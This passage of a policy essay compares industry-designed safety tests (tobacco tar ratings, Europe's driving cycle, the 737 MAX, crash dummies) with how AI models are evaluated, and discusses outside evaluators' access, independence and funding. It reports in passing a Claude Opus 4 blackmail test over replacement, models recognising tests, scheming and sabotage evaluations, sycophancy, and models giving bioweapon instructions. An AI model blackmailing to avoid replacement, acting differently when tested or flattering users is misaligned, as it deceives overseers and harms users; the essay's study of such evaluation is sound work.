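Defenders of the regulators reply that officials have to get their expertise from somewhere. Few people understand how a model might help with a virus, and many of those who do work for or with developers. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry involvement is unavoidable and useful, and call such involvement capture only when it puts private interests unjustly ahead of public ones. Companies also borrow from each other without any regulator involved. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's framework, and noted that it had adopted separate reports on capabilities and safeguards in parallel with Anthropic's updated policy.

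Regulators can add to the categories they borrow from developers. California lowered the level of harm that counts as catastrophic, protected employees who report dangers and required developers to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York set a 72-hour limit for such reports. The EU kept manipulation as a risk category. China's standard, discussed earlier, covers many harms that no Western framework mentions, which shows that a government with its own priorities can write its own list.

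These additions mostly concern how serious a harm must be, how quickly companies must report it and who may speak about it. Apart from the EU's four risks, they do little to change what companies test for, and none sets a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Officials would need tests and staff independent of the developer to set one, so Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for people outside the industry. Some of the work would require fewer resources. The AI Office already receives each signatory's updated framework within five business days, so its staff could compare the old and new texts themselves and publish what the company left out.

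## What happened when other industries designed their own safety tests?

Governments relied on manufacturers' measurements long before anyone tested a chatbot. People have used cigarettes, cars and airliners long enough for researchers to compare the test results with what happened to users.

### The smoking machine

In the early 1950s, studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and American cigarette companies began advertising filtered brands as low in tar. Each company measured tar in its own way, so buyers couldn't compare the claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, persuaded the companies to drop tar figures in 1960. In 1966, the US Public Health Service concluded that less tar probably meant less harm. The FTC then allowed the figures again if they came from a standard test called the Cambridge Filter method.

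The test used a machine that took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until only a butt remained. A pad trapped the particles in the smoke, and the laboratory subtracted the water and nicotine:

Tar = particles collected − water − nicotine

The Federal Trade Commission's test for cigarette tar used the same puff settings that researchers at the American Tobacco Company had published in 1936 and called arbitrary. Pillsbury (1996), in *Review of the Federal Trade Commission Method for Determining Cigarette Tar*, recalls asking C. L. Ogg, the government chemist behind the method, how he had chosen the settings. Ogg said he had timed smokers with a stopwatch on trains and in meetings, and found that they differed too much to call any of them average. A scientist who had met two of the American Tobacco researchers said that they had watched their friends smoke at parties.

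The FTC knew that the smoking machine used to test cigarettes didn't smoke like a person. Peeler explains in *Cigarette Testing and the Federal Trade Commission* that the agency wanted a fair comparison between brands. But people smoked low-tar brands differently from high-tar ones, so the comparison couldn't guide their choice.

Cigarette manufacturers lowered their scores on the smoking-machine test partly by cutting tiny holes in the paper around the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. If that air makes up half of each puff, the machine's 35-millilitre puff contains 17.5 millilitres of smoke, because the machine leaves the holes open. A smoker who covers the holes with their lips and takes a 50-millilitre puff gets 50 millilitres of smoke, nearly three times as much.

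Addicted smokers did this, often without realising, because they needed a certain amount of nicotine, and the tar came with it. According to a review by the National Cancer Institute (2001), the tar that machines measured in American cigarettes fell by more than 60% over about 50 years, but the risk of disease did not fall. Blood tests for a by-product of nicotine showed little or no relationship between a brand's nicotine rating and how much nicotine its smokers took in. The companies had designed cigarettes to produce this mismatch. In 1975, one company tested its designs on smokers and found that Light and Regular cigarettes delivered the same amount of tar and nicotine.

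Complaints from rival companies exposed one of the worst cases, Brown & Williamson's Barclay cigarette. Its filter had channels that stayed open in the testing machine but closed between a smoker's lips. The FTC withdrew Barclay's rating of 1 milligram of tar and estimated the true figure at 3 to 7. Brown & Williamson replied that the whole rating system was deceptive. When the FTC asked more generally whether it should take into account how people smoke, Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds and American Brands answered that smokers' behavior was irrelevant to the test.

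Health data took time to settle the question and were misleading at first. Early studies found less lung cancer among smokers of filtered or low-tar brands, which the FTC took as a reason to keep the test in the 1980s. But lung cancer rates kept rising after these brands had come to dominate the market.

After the FTC closed its own laboratory, largely to save money, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association and lobbying arm, ran the cigarette tests from 1987, and an FTC contractor made unannounced inspections. In 1994, an expert committee concluded that the test rested on "cursory observations" of smokers. According to the National Cancer Institute (1996), the committee recommended publishing the range of tar that most smokers would get from each brand and re-examining the test at least every five years. The FTC proposed changes in 1997, and the companies argued for keeping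 the old method.

The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance in November 2008, saying the ratings were "confusing at best" and likely to mislead people (Federal Register, 2008). The four major manufacturers opposed the withdrawal, and Philip Morris warned that companies would go back to measuring tar in incompatible ways. The FTC had no replacement because scientists had not agreed on one. For more than forty years, ratings that carried the FTC's name had encouraged some smokers to switch brands when they might have quit.

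### Europe's driving cycle

European regulators also measured car emissions by using a machine to imitate behaviour, in this case driving. A laboratory put a new car on rollers and ran it through a fixed pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Regulators issued the cycle, so this case mainly shows what manufacturers could do once they knew the test. For example, they could fit a system that switches the engine off at a standstill, which saves a lot of fuel in a test with long stops but very little on a motorway.

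The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, compared official fuel consumption figures with fuel records from real drivers. Its report *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) points out that the test cycle was not originally designed to measure average fuel consumption or carbon dioxide, and that some of its features allowed artificially low results. The ICCT said it did not mean to incriminate manufacturers.

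A later edition of *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) covered about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. In 2017, new cars used 39% more fuel on the road than in the test, according to a summary republished by CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers. The gap had more than quadrupled since 2001. The table uses an assumed gap of 8% for 2001, which is consistent with that increase.

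| Year | Official emissions | Gap | Emissions on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 g/km | about 8% | about 184 g/km |
| 2017 | 119 g/km | 39% | about 165 g/km |

Unlike low-tar cigarettes, the cars did improve, but their emissions fell by only about 18 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with 51 in laboratory tests. Nearly two-thirds of the measured improvement therefore appeared only in the laboratory. The Global Fuel Economy Initiative's *New analysis shows real-world fuel economy ‘gap’ stabilising* gives about the same share.

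Volkswagen, by contrast, committed fraud by fitting its diesel cars with software that recognised the official test and reduced nitrogen oxide emissions during the test. *Test v real-world fuel consumption gap widens* mentions that the ICCT helped to uncover this. But the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption affected the whole market and didn't depend on such software, so catching every manufacturer that cheated would have left most of the gap in place.

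The EU replaced the cycle with a more realistic laboratory test, the WLTP, which it phased in from 2017. Early results were encouraging. The ICCT found that carbon dioxide emissions from 2018 cars were about 21% higher on the new test than on the old one, and about 14% higher on the road than on the new test. A car rated at 100 grams under the old test would therefore get about 121 under the new one and emit about 138 on the road. The EU also introduced tests on public roads for nitrogen oxides and some other pollutants, using portable instruments fitted to the car.

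In a press release republished as Brave New Europe's *ICCT*, Tietge says that the gap grew far less in the United States than in Europe, and credits the long US practice of independently checking cars already on the road.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Before the 737 MAX entered service in 2017, some Boeing employees helped certify it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while Boeing paid their wages. Congress had required the FAA to let companies such as Boeing carry out part of the certification of their own aircraft.

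The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control system, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights within five months, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in 2019.

The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. Shepardson (2020) quotes the committee's chairman as saying that a separate review by the Transportation Department's inspector general reinforced some of the report's findings.

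Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if the 737 Max's MCAS activated when it shouldn't. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that a test pilot in Boeing's own simulator took more than ten seconds and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing didn't tell the FAA, its customers or the airlines' pilots. It had no duty to do so, according to the committee's findings in Business Jet Traveler.

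The arrangement for passing such warnings to the FAA also failed in 2016, when a Boeing employee authorised to act for the agency raised a concern inside the company but did not relay it to the agency. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports the House committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

The committee's chairman complained that the aircraft was "compliant and not safe", according to Good Morning America. The FAA answered that its certification process had consistently produced safe designs, but promised to change its oversight of delegated work. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA.

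### The average man in the driving seat

The crash-test dummy is a more favorable example of industry expertise. Its sensors help estimate the injuries a person would have suffered in a crash. In 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Rival to U.S. Model* reported that General Motors was asking the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to approve its new dummy, the Hybrid III. The company had helped write the specifications for the government's existing dummy but was dissatisfied with how it responded in a crash. NHTSA allowed manufacturers to use the Hybrid III from 1986 and later required it in its main frontal crash test.

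General Motors had improved the dummy's movements but kept its size, which was that of a man of average height and weight. That size became a dangerous choice when cars got air bags, because short drivers sit close to the steering wheel and an inflating bag can hit them hard. In its rule introducing a small female dummy, NHTSA noted that very short women seemed to be the largest group of drivers who might be unable to sit far enough away, even with a seat belt on.

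The new dummy only partly fixed the omission. It represents a woman smaller than about 95% of American women, and Vogel (2026) objects that it is a scaled-down male dummy that lacks important physical features that distinguish women's bodies from men's. In the side-impact test against a pole, the female dummy sits only in the driver's seat.

Body sizes have also changed. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the "mid-sized" male crash-test dummy of 1986 is now closer in size to a mid-sized American woman, and no approved dummy represents heavier people.

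Researchers could look for the effects of these choices in records of real crashes, so they didn't have to argue from the design of the dummy alone. NHTSA reports that the difference between women's and men's risk of death in similar crashes was 18.3% in cars from model years 1960 to 2009 and 2.9% in those from 2015 to 2020. Those figures can't show how much of the improvement came from female dummies, since newer cars also had better belts, air bags and structures. They also cover only deaths, so the difference in injuries could be larger. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2023) still found that some groups faced greater risks of injury or death than others.

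### What separated better outcomes from worse

| Case | Who ran or judged the tests | What exposed the problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar ratings | FTC laboratory, then the industry's | Rivals' complaints, blood tests, disease records | Guidance withdrawn after 42 years |
| Driving cycle | Laboratories testing cars that manufacturers supplied | Drivers' fuel records | New laboratory test, plus road tests for some pollutants |
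| 737 MAX | The FAA, and Boeing staff acting for it | Two crashes | Grounding, then a duty to disclose |
| Hybrid III | Manufacturers and NHTSA | Air-bag injuries, crash records | Further dummies added |

Records of real outcomes mattered in every case, but they had to be available in time and come from someone other than the manufacturer. Fuel records accumulate in months, whereas lung cancer takes decades to appear. The blood tests were a useful compromise because they could show, long before anyone fell ill, what smokers had absorbed.

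Having an outside body score the test helped less than critics of self-testing might expect. The FTC ran the tar test in its own laboratory for about twenty years, but its machine accurately measured the wrong thing. Independence matters more when the result depends on judgement. An FAA employee with the simulator result could have questioned the four-second assumption without worrying about Boeing's production schedule, but the committee's account of overruled experts shows that independence from Boeing was not enough.

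A regulator also needs the power to change a test and staff who know how to do it. The FTC had the power but admitted that it lacked the scientific expertise to design a better test. In 1978, it also declined to change how far each cigarette was inserted into the smoking machine, partly because new results wouldn't be comparable with old ones. The EU accepted that loss of comparability when it replaced its driving cycle, and it got more accurate results.

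Lawsuits were slower but uncovered things no test would have. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the major tobacco companies had marketed low-tar cigarettes as less harmful while recognising internally that they weren't. However, an official test can make it harder to hold companies liable. Philip Morris told the Supreme Court that the FTC had required companies to publish tar ratings and had authorised terms based on them, and the FTC had to explain that it had done neither.

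The cases suggest that a government can use an industry-designed test if outsiders record the harm itself, officials can revise the test without the industry's consent, and passing doesn't protect a company that knows its product is dangerous. Four cases can't prove this, particularly since three are well known because something went wrong. The Hybrid III does at least show that a manufacturer can produce a better instrument than the government had.

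### The tobacco comparison

Some critics think that AI companies are following the tobacco industry's example. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, recalls that tobacco companies paid for research that cast doubt on the harm of smoking. She argues that AI companies also do much of the research on their own products, have become more secretive about it since 2020, and have ties to many of the academics who might check them. She cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some time worked for large technology companies or received funding from them. She concludes that governments should act before there is proof of harm. They should set up independent research institutes, and could require developers to register their models and monitor the effects.

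Past funding can't show that a particular finding is wrong, and Hiscott accepts that the comparison has limits. The tobacco companies maintained for decades that smoking caused no disease, so they couldn't advertise a safer cigarette without admitting that their existing ones were dangerous. Several AI companies, by contrast, warn publicly about their products and publish embarrassing results, such as the blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and the gap that OpenAI found between its tests and real use. The evidence described so far shows AI developers reporting selectively, which is less serious than hiding proof that their safety scores were meaningless.

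Hiscott mentions the cynical explanation that the warnings make AI companies look like the only people able to solve the problem, and so give them more control over regulation. That may be true of some executives. But if denying a danger and announcing it both count as signs of bad faith, we can't tell from a company's statements whether it is acting in good faith.

The tar test supports a different worry, that a safety test can mislead even when nobody lies. Health officials endorsed it because they believed lower scores would save lives. Once companies competed on the number, they had a reason to lower it in whatever way was easiest. AI developers can likewise improve their scores in the easiest way when they train models against a familiar benchmark. Users may also reword a refused request until a chatbot answers, much as smokers draw harder on a weak cigarette. A test that includes each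 question only once would miss this. Models that recognise tests partly resemble Volkswagen's software, though engineers wrote that software deliberately, while a model may pick up the behaviour in training.

The comparison with cigarettes and cars is weaker where it depends on having one thing to measure. Cigarette tests can measure tar, and crash tests can assess whether a crash would kill someone. A chatbot can recommend the wrong dose of a drug, help with a cyberattack or deepen a lonely teenager's dependence on it, and no single test could cover all of these harms.

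AI tests also change much faster, which helps because a bad benchmark is unlikely to remain the official measure for 42 years. But NHTSA could study cars from 2015 to 2020 because people kept driving them for years. A developer may replace a model within months, before a slow harm appears or anyone works out which version caused it.

The scarcity of outcome records for AI is the most serious difference, and the easiest to reduce. Officials record fatal crashes regardless of who made the car, while AI incident databases depend largely on what journalists report. Some existing records could help without developers' cooperation. For example, poison centres already take calls about children who have had too much paracetamol, and their staff could ask whether a chatbot had suggested the dose.

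## Do expertise and access make developers the right people to define the tests?

A developer can check whether a chatbot recommends dangerous doses before releasing it, whereas poison centres could show this only after some parents had acted on the advice. The developer's engineers can search the training data for the source of the fault and compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to find out when it began. They can also switch off the filters that screen the model's answers and read its chain of thought. Then they can change the training and repeat the test.

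If a chatbot doesn't explain how to make a poison when asked, an outside tester with only public access may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. The difference matters because users may find a way around the filter.

Testing a finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates models for safety risks, wants outside evaluators to have access sooner. Until they do, its argument favours developers' own staff, who already have that access.

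Developers also employ many of the specialists. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of a British safety consultancy who has worked on AI evaluations for the UK government, thinks that anyone with enough expertise has probably come into contact with company staff. Some of those staff are themselves critical of the easy measures. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic paper from November 2026 arguing that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. Developers have records of real use and can retrain a model or postpone its release. Since they can both find and fix problems, it seems natural to let them decide how to look for them.

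### Advantages that a company could share

Developers could show outsiders most of what they see, since people don't have to work for a company to examine a checkpoint or an unfiltered model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

Outside testing depends heavily on the developer's permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of which were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so METR could test them without the companies' involvement.

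Outside researchers may not be allowed to test a company's chatbot at all. According to Stanford HAI, a Stanford University research institute, leading companies' terms of service prohibit independent safety research, including attempts to jailbreak their models. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a "safe harbor", a promise not to punish such work. Criminals could abuse that promise by posing as researchers, but some companies already make it to people who look for security flaws in ordinary software.

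Some secrecy is reasonable because leaks are a real risk. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the tension between an evaluator's need for access and a developer's wish to keep its model private, and argues for protecting both sides.

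Expertise is harder to share than access, but developers aren't the only ones who have it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) designs and runs its own tests and has built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. An outsider may even get better results from a model than its developer does. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.51 when METR tested it and later scored 0.21 when Anthropic did. Anthropic noted that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable, so different test conditions may explain some of the gap.

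A developer has the power to change its model, which is a good reason to send it the test results but a weak reason to let it define the tests. Similarly, a health inspector can decide what counts as dirty in a kitchen that only the restaurant can clean.

### Four days to test Astra

When outsiders get access, the company usually sets the terms. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI to have five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and ended up with four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

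Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that testers often have to share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that such problems arise because the arrangement is voluntary and testers have to stay on the developers' "good side."

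Evaluators have other ties to the companies. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments, but it gets access to unreleased models and doesn't pay for all the computing it uses. It acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also disclosed that it worked from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. These disclosures let readers take the conflicts into account but don't remove them.

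In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. The two companies also have a commercial partnership to get more businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that neither company mentioned the possible conflict of interest in its press release, and Anthropic did not respond to NPR's request for comment.

Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on who defines the word. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, rules out any other significant commercial business with the company. A large consultancy could meet Anthropic's condition because it has many other clients, but it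 would probably fail the Forum's. Several of the letter's signatories run evaluation organisations, so they also have an interest in how strict the rules are.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and sees some of what its staff see. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic committed to an embedded evaluator programme, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

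Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms Anthropic announced in October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted text. Reuters had reported earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers published, so these terms suggest that the evaluators gained some concessions in the negotiations.

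OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four outside groups. Their work differs a good deal from METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
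| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities only within that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and scope of OpenAI's alignment tests | Only approved models, documents and researchers |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | Few details published |

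Apollo's terms for conversations with OpenAI staff, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), show how a small restriction can affect a finding. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against office rumours but makes informal warnings harder to use, and those warnings may be the main reason for talking to engineers.

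Critics say OpenAI broke its September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion before the company fired him, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

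Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve research team members. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the objection. The terms also give outsiders far more time than the few days SecureBio got. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months.

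### Who chooses the question?

An outside evaluator can have access, independence, or the authority to choose the question without having the other two. Similarly, a company could open all its accounts to an auditor and have no influence over her pay, yet ask her to check only the travel expenses. She would have access and independence, but no authority to choose the question.

Developers tend to choose what is tested and let outsiders choose the methods. OpenAI describes its work with independent laboratories as open-ended testing in which the laboratories apply their own methods to a particular capability or risk. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) likewise presents outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' claims, add independent methods and supplement developers' expertise. In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to follow.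 *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of them is time to fix problems before publication. That is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but a company could also use the time to make damaging findings seem outdated.

METR has more freedom than most outside evaluators. At OpenAI, it can decide what to look for within the chosen training run. But OpenAI acknowledged that the assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October, which was meant to identify the worst plausible results of a developer's AI agents.

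Transluce's task bears most directly on who sets the terms, because Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. If it finds that a test for deception mostly measures something else, it can tell the public as well as OpenAI. But its remit covers only alignment, and none of the six assignments in the table is about bias, energy use or the pay of data labellers, topics that Reuel and colleagues found developers' reports often left out.

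Having someone other than the developer test a model doesn't necessarily change what is tested. In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests on each other's models. Each gave the other special access with relaxed safety filters. According to Techzine, they tested for misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation, which were already familiar concerns at both companies.

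OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. Anthropic's Claude models were more cautious, but they often flattered users and sometimes confirmed delusions. The exchange produced embarrassing findings for both companies, which counts against the suspicion that competitors would go easy on each other. But the exchange also depended on goodwill. Soon afterwards, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of use, though both companies said this had nothing to do with the tests.

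On questions where the answer was uncertain, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up. Which behaviour is safer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer:

Score = right answers − penalty × wrong answers

Here are invented results for 100 questions.

| | Cautious model | Willing model |
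|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 25 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 40 |
| Declined | 70 | 10 |
| Score with no penalty | 25 | 50 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 20 | 10 |

The two models score the same when the penalty is about 0.71. A penalty near zero makes sense for a pub quiz, so the willing model wins there, but the penalty should be well above 1 for a question about a child's dose of paracetamol, which favors the cautious model. Neither access to the models nor independence from their makers is enough to decide what the penalty should be.

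### Turning access into evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised. To support a conclusion, an evaluator who can open every file still needs a clear question, a sound method and enough time.

METR's investigators saw a great deal of confidential material when they examined the Hugging Face intrusion, but they had only six days at OpenAI's offices. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI agents they relied on for much of the analysis often produced output that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More access without more people or time would have left them with more unread material.

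Good tests depend on method as much as time. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a July 2025 AISI report criticising tests for scheming, where researchers look for signs that a model is secretly doing things its makers don't want. AISI found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and led to exaggerated conclusions. It compared them to studies from the 1970s in which excited researchers thought that chimpanzees had learned sign language. As a control in the blackmail test on Claude Opus 4, for example, researchers could remove the plan to replace the model from the emails it reads and see whether it still attempts blackmail.

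Aengus Lynch, who led Anthropic's research on blackmail, defended such scenarios as a way to teach people what the risks look like. He said the researchers had set out to create a shockingly harmful demonstration. That is a fair purpose for a demonstration, but AISI was right to ask for more from a measurement. AISI, a public body, needed no secret access to challenge how the field tested for a disposition.

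Developers have full access to their own models, but the evidence they publish can still be thin. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examines the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it counts among the most detailed of spring 2025. Critics still complained that the companies mostly gave scores without explaining why those scores showed that a model was safe. For instance, OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on most of its biology tests. It concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats, but did not state what result would have led it to a different conclusion.

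The number of attempts a model gets can also greatly change its score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it later allowed the model several attempts, as a real user might, the score rose to about 0.72.

Anthropic's general reason for keeping some evidence private is that publishing it could help malicious people or reveal commercial secrets, such as details of training. That doesn't explain why a company couldn't announce beforehand which score would lead it to add safeguards, since an attacker would learn very little from the number.

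### What happens to outsiders' findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Harvard study published in November 2026, looked for public signs that companies act on what outsiders find. It collected 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings, of which 211 were adverse and concerned an identifiable model or developer.

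The researchers judged 179 findings to involve significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. A response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, but it counted only if the company explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

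The 86% figure is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a developer that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without crediting the people who found it, would count as not having responded. The figure also doesn't measure whether companies treat their own staff's findings any better. Stephen Casper, one of the study's authors, also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, though this doesn't affect the count.

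Even with these limits, the study weakens the claim that outside testing already keeps developers in check. If companies do respond, they could easily prove it by publishing what they changed and why. Leicht warns in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that if alarming results repeatedly have no visible consequence, people learn to ignore the next one. The finding also gives some support to developers' claim that their own tests are more useful because they have the power to act on them. But if developers seldom act on sound findings because they came from outside, the remedy is to require developers to respond.

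### Giving someone else the choice

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. He told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power". NPR reports that the European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them. A law could have given SecureBio its 20 business days, but it would then delay each release by about four weeks unless the evaluators started during training. If the law specified the test as well as the time, it could repeat the mistake of the tar ratings.

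Public money would let evaluators keep operating after a dispute with a developer, but good tests are expensive. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a demanding test of hacking would require buying information about unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Private donations spare taxpayers this expense but create a different conflict of interest. Leicht points out that many evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for more evaluation.

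He suggests letting evaluators become ordinary businesses that government institutes or civil society groups hire and direct. Developers would then no longer choose who tests them. But the hiring body would need enough expertise to ask good questions and recognise poor answers. It would also have few evaluators to choose from, because the field has only a few dozen organisations. Developers, in turn, would have to trust their secrets to people they hadn't picked.

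Evaluators who chose their own questions would face temptations too. Leicht argues that frightening discoveries about what a model can do get much more attention from journalists and on social media than careful estimates of how often it would do it. Developers can also benefit from these discoveries, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful.
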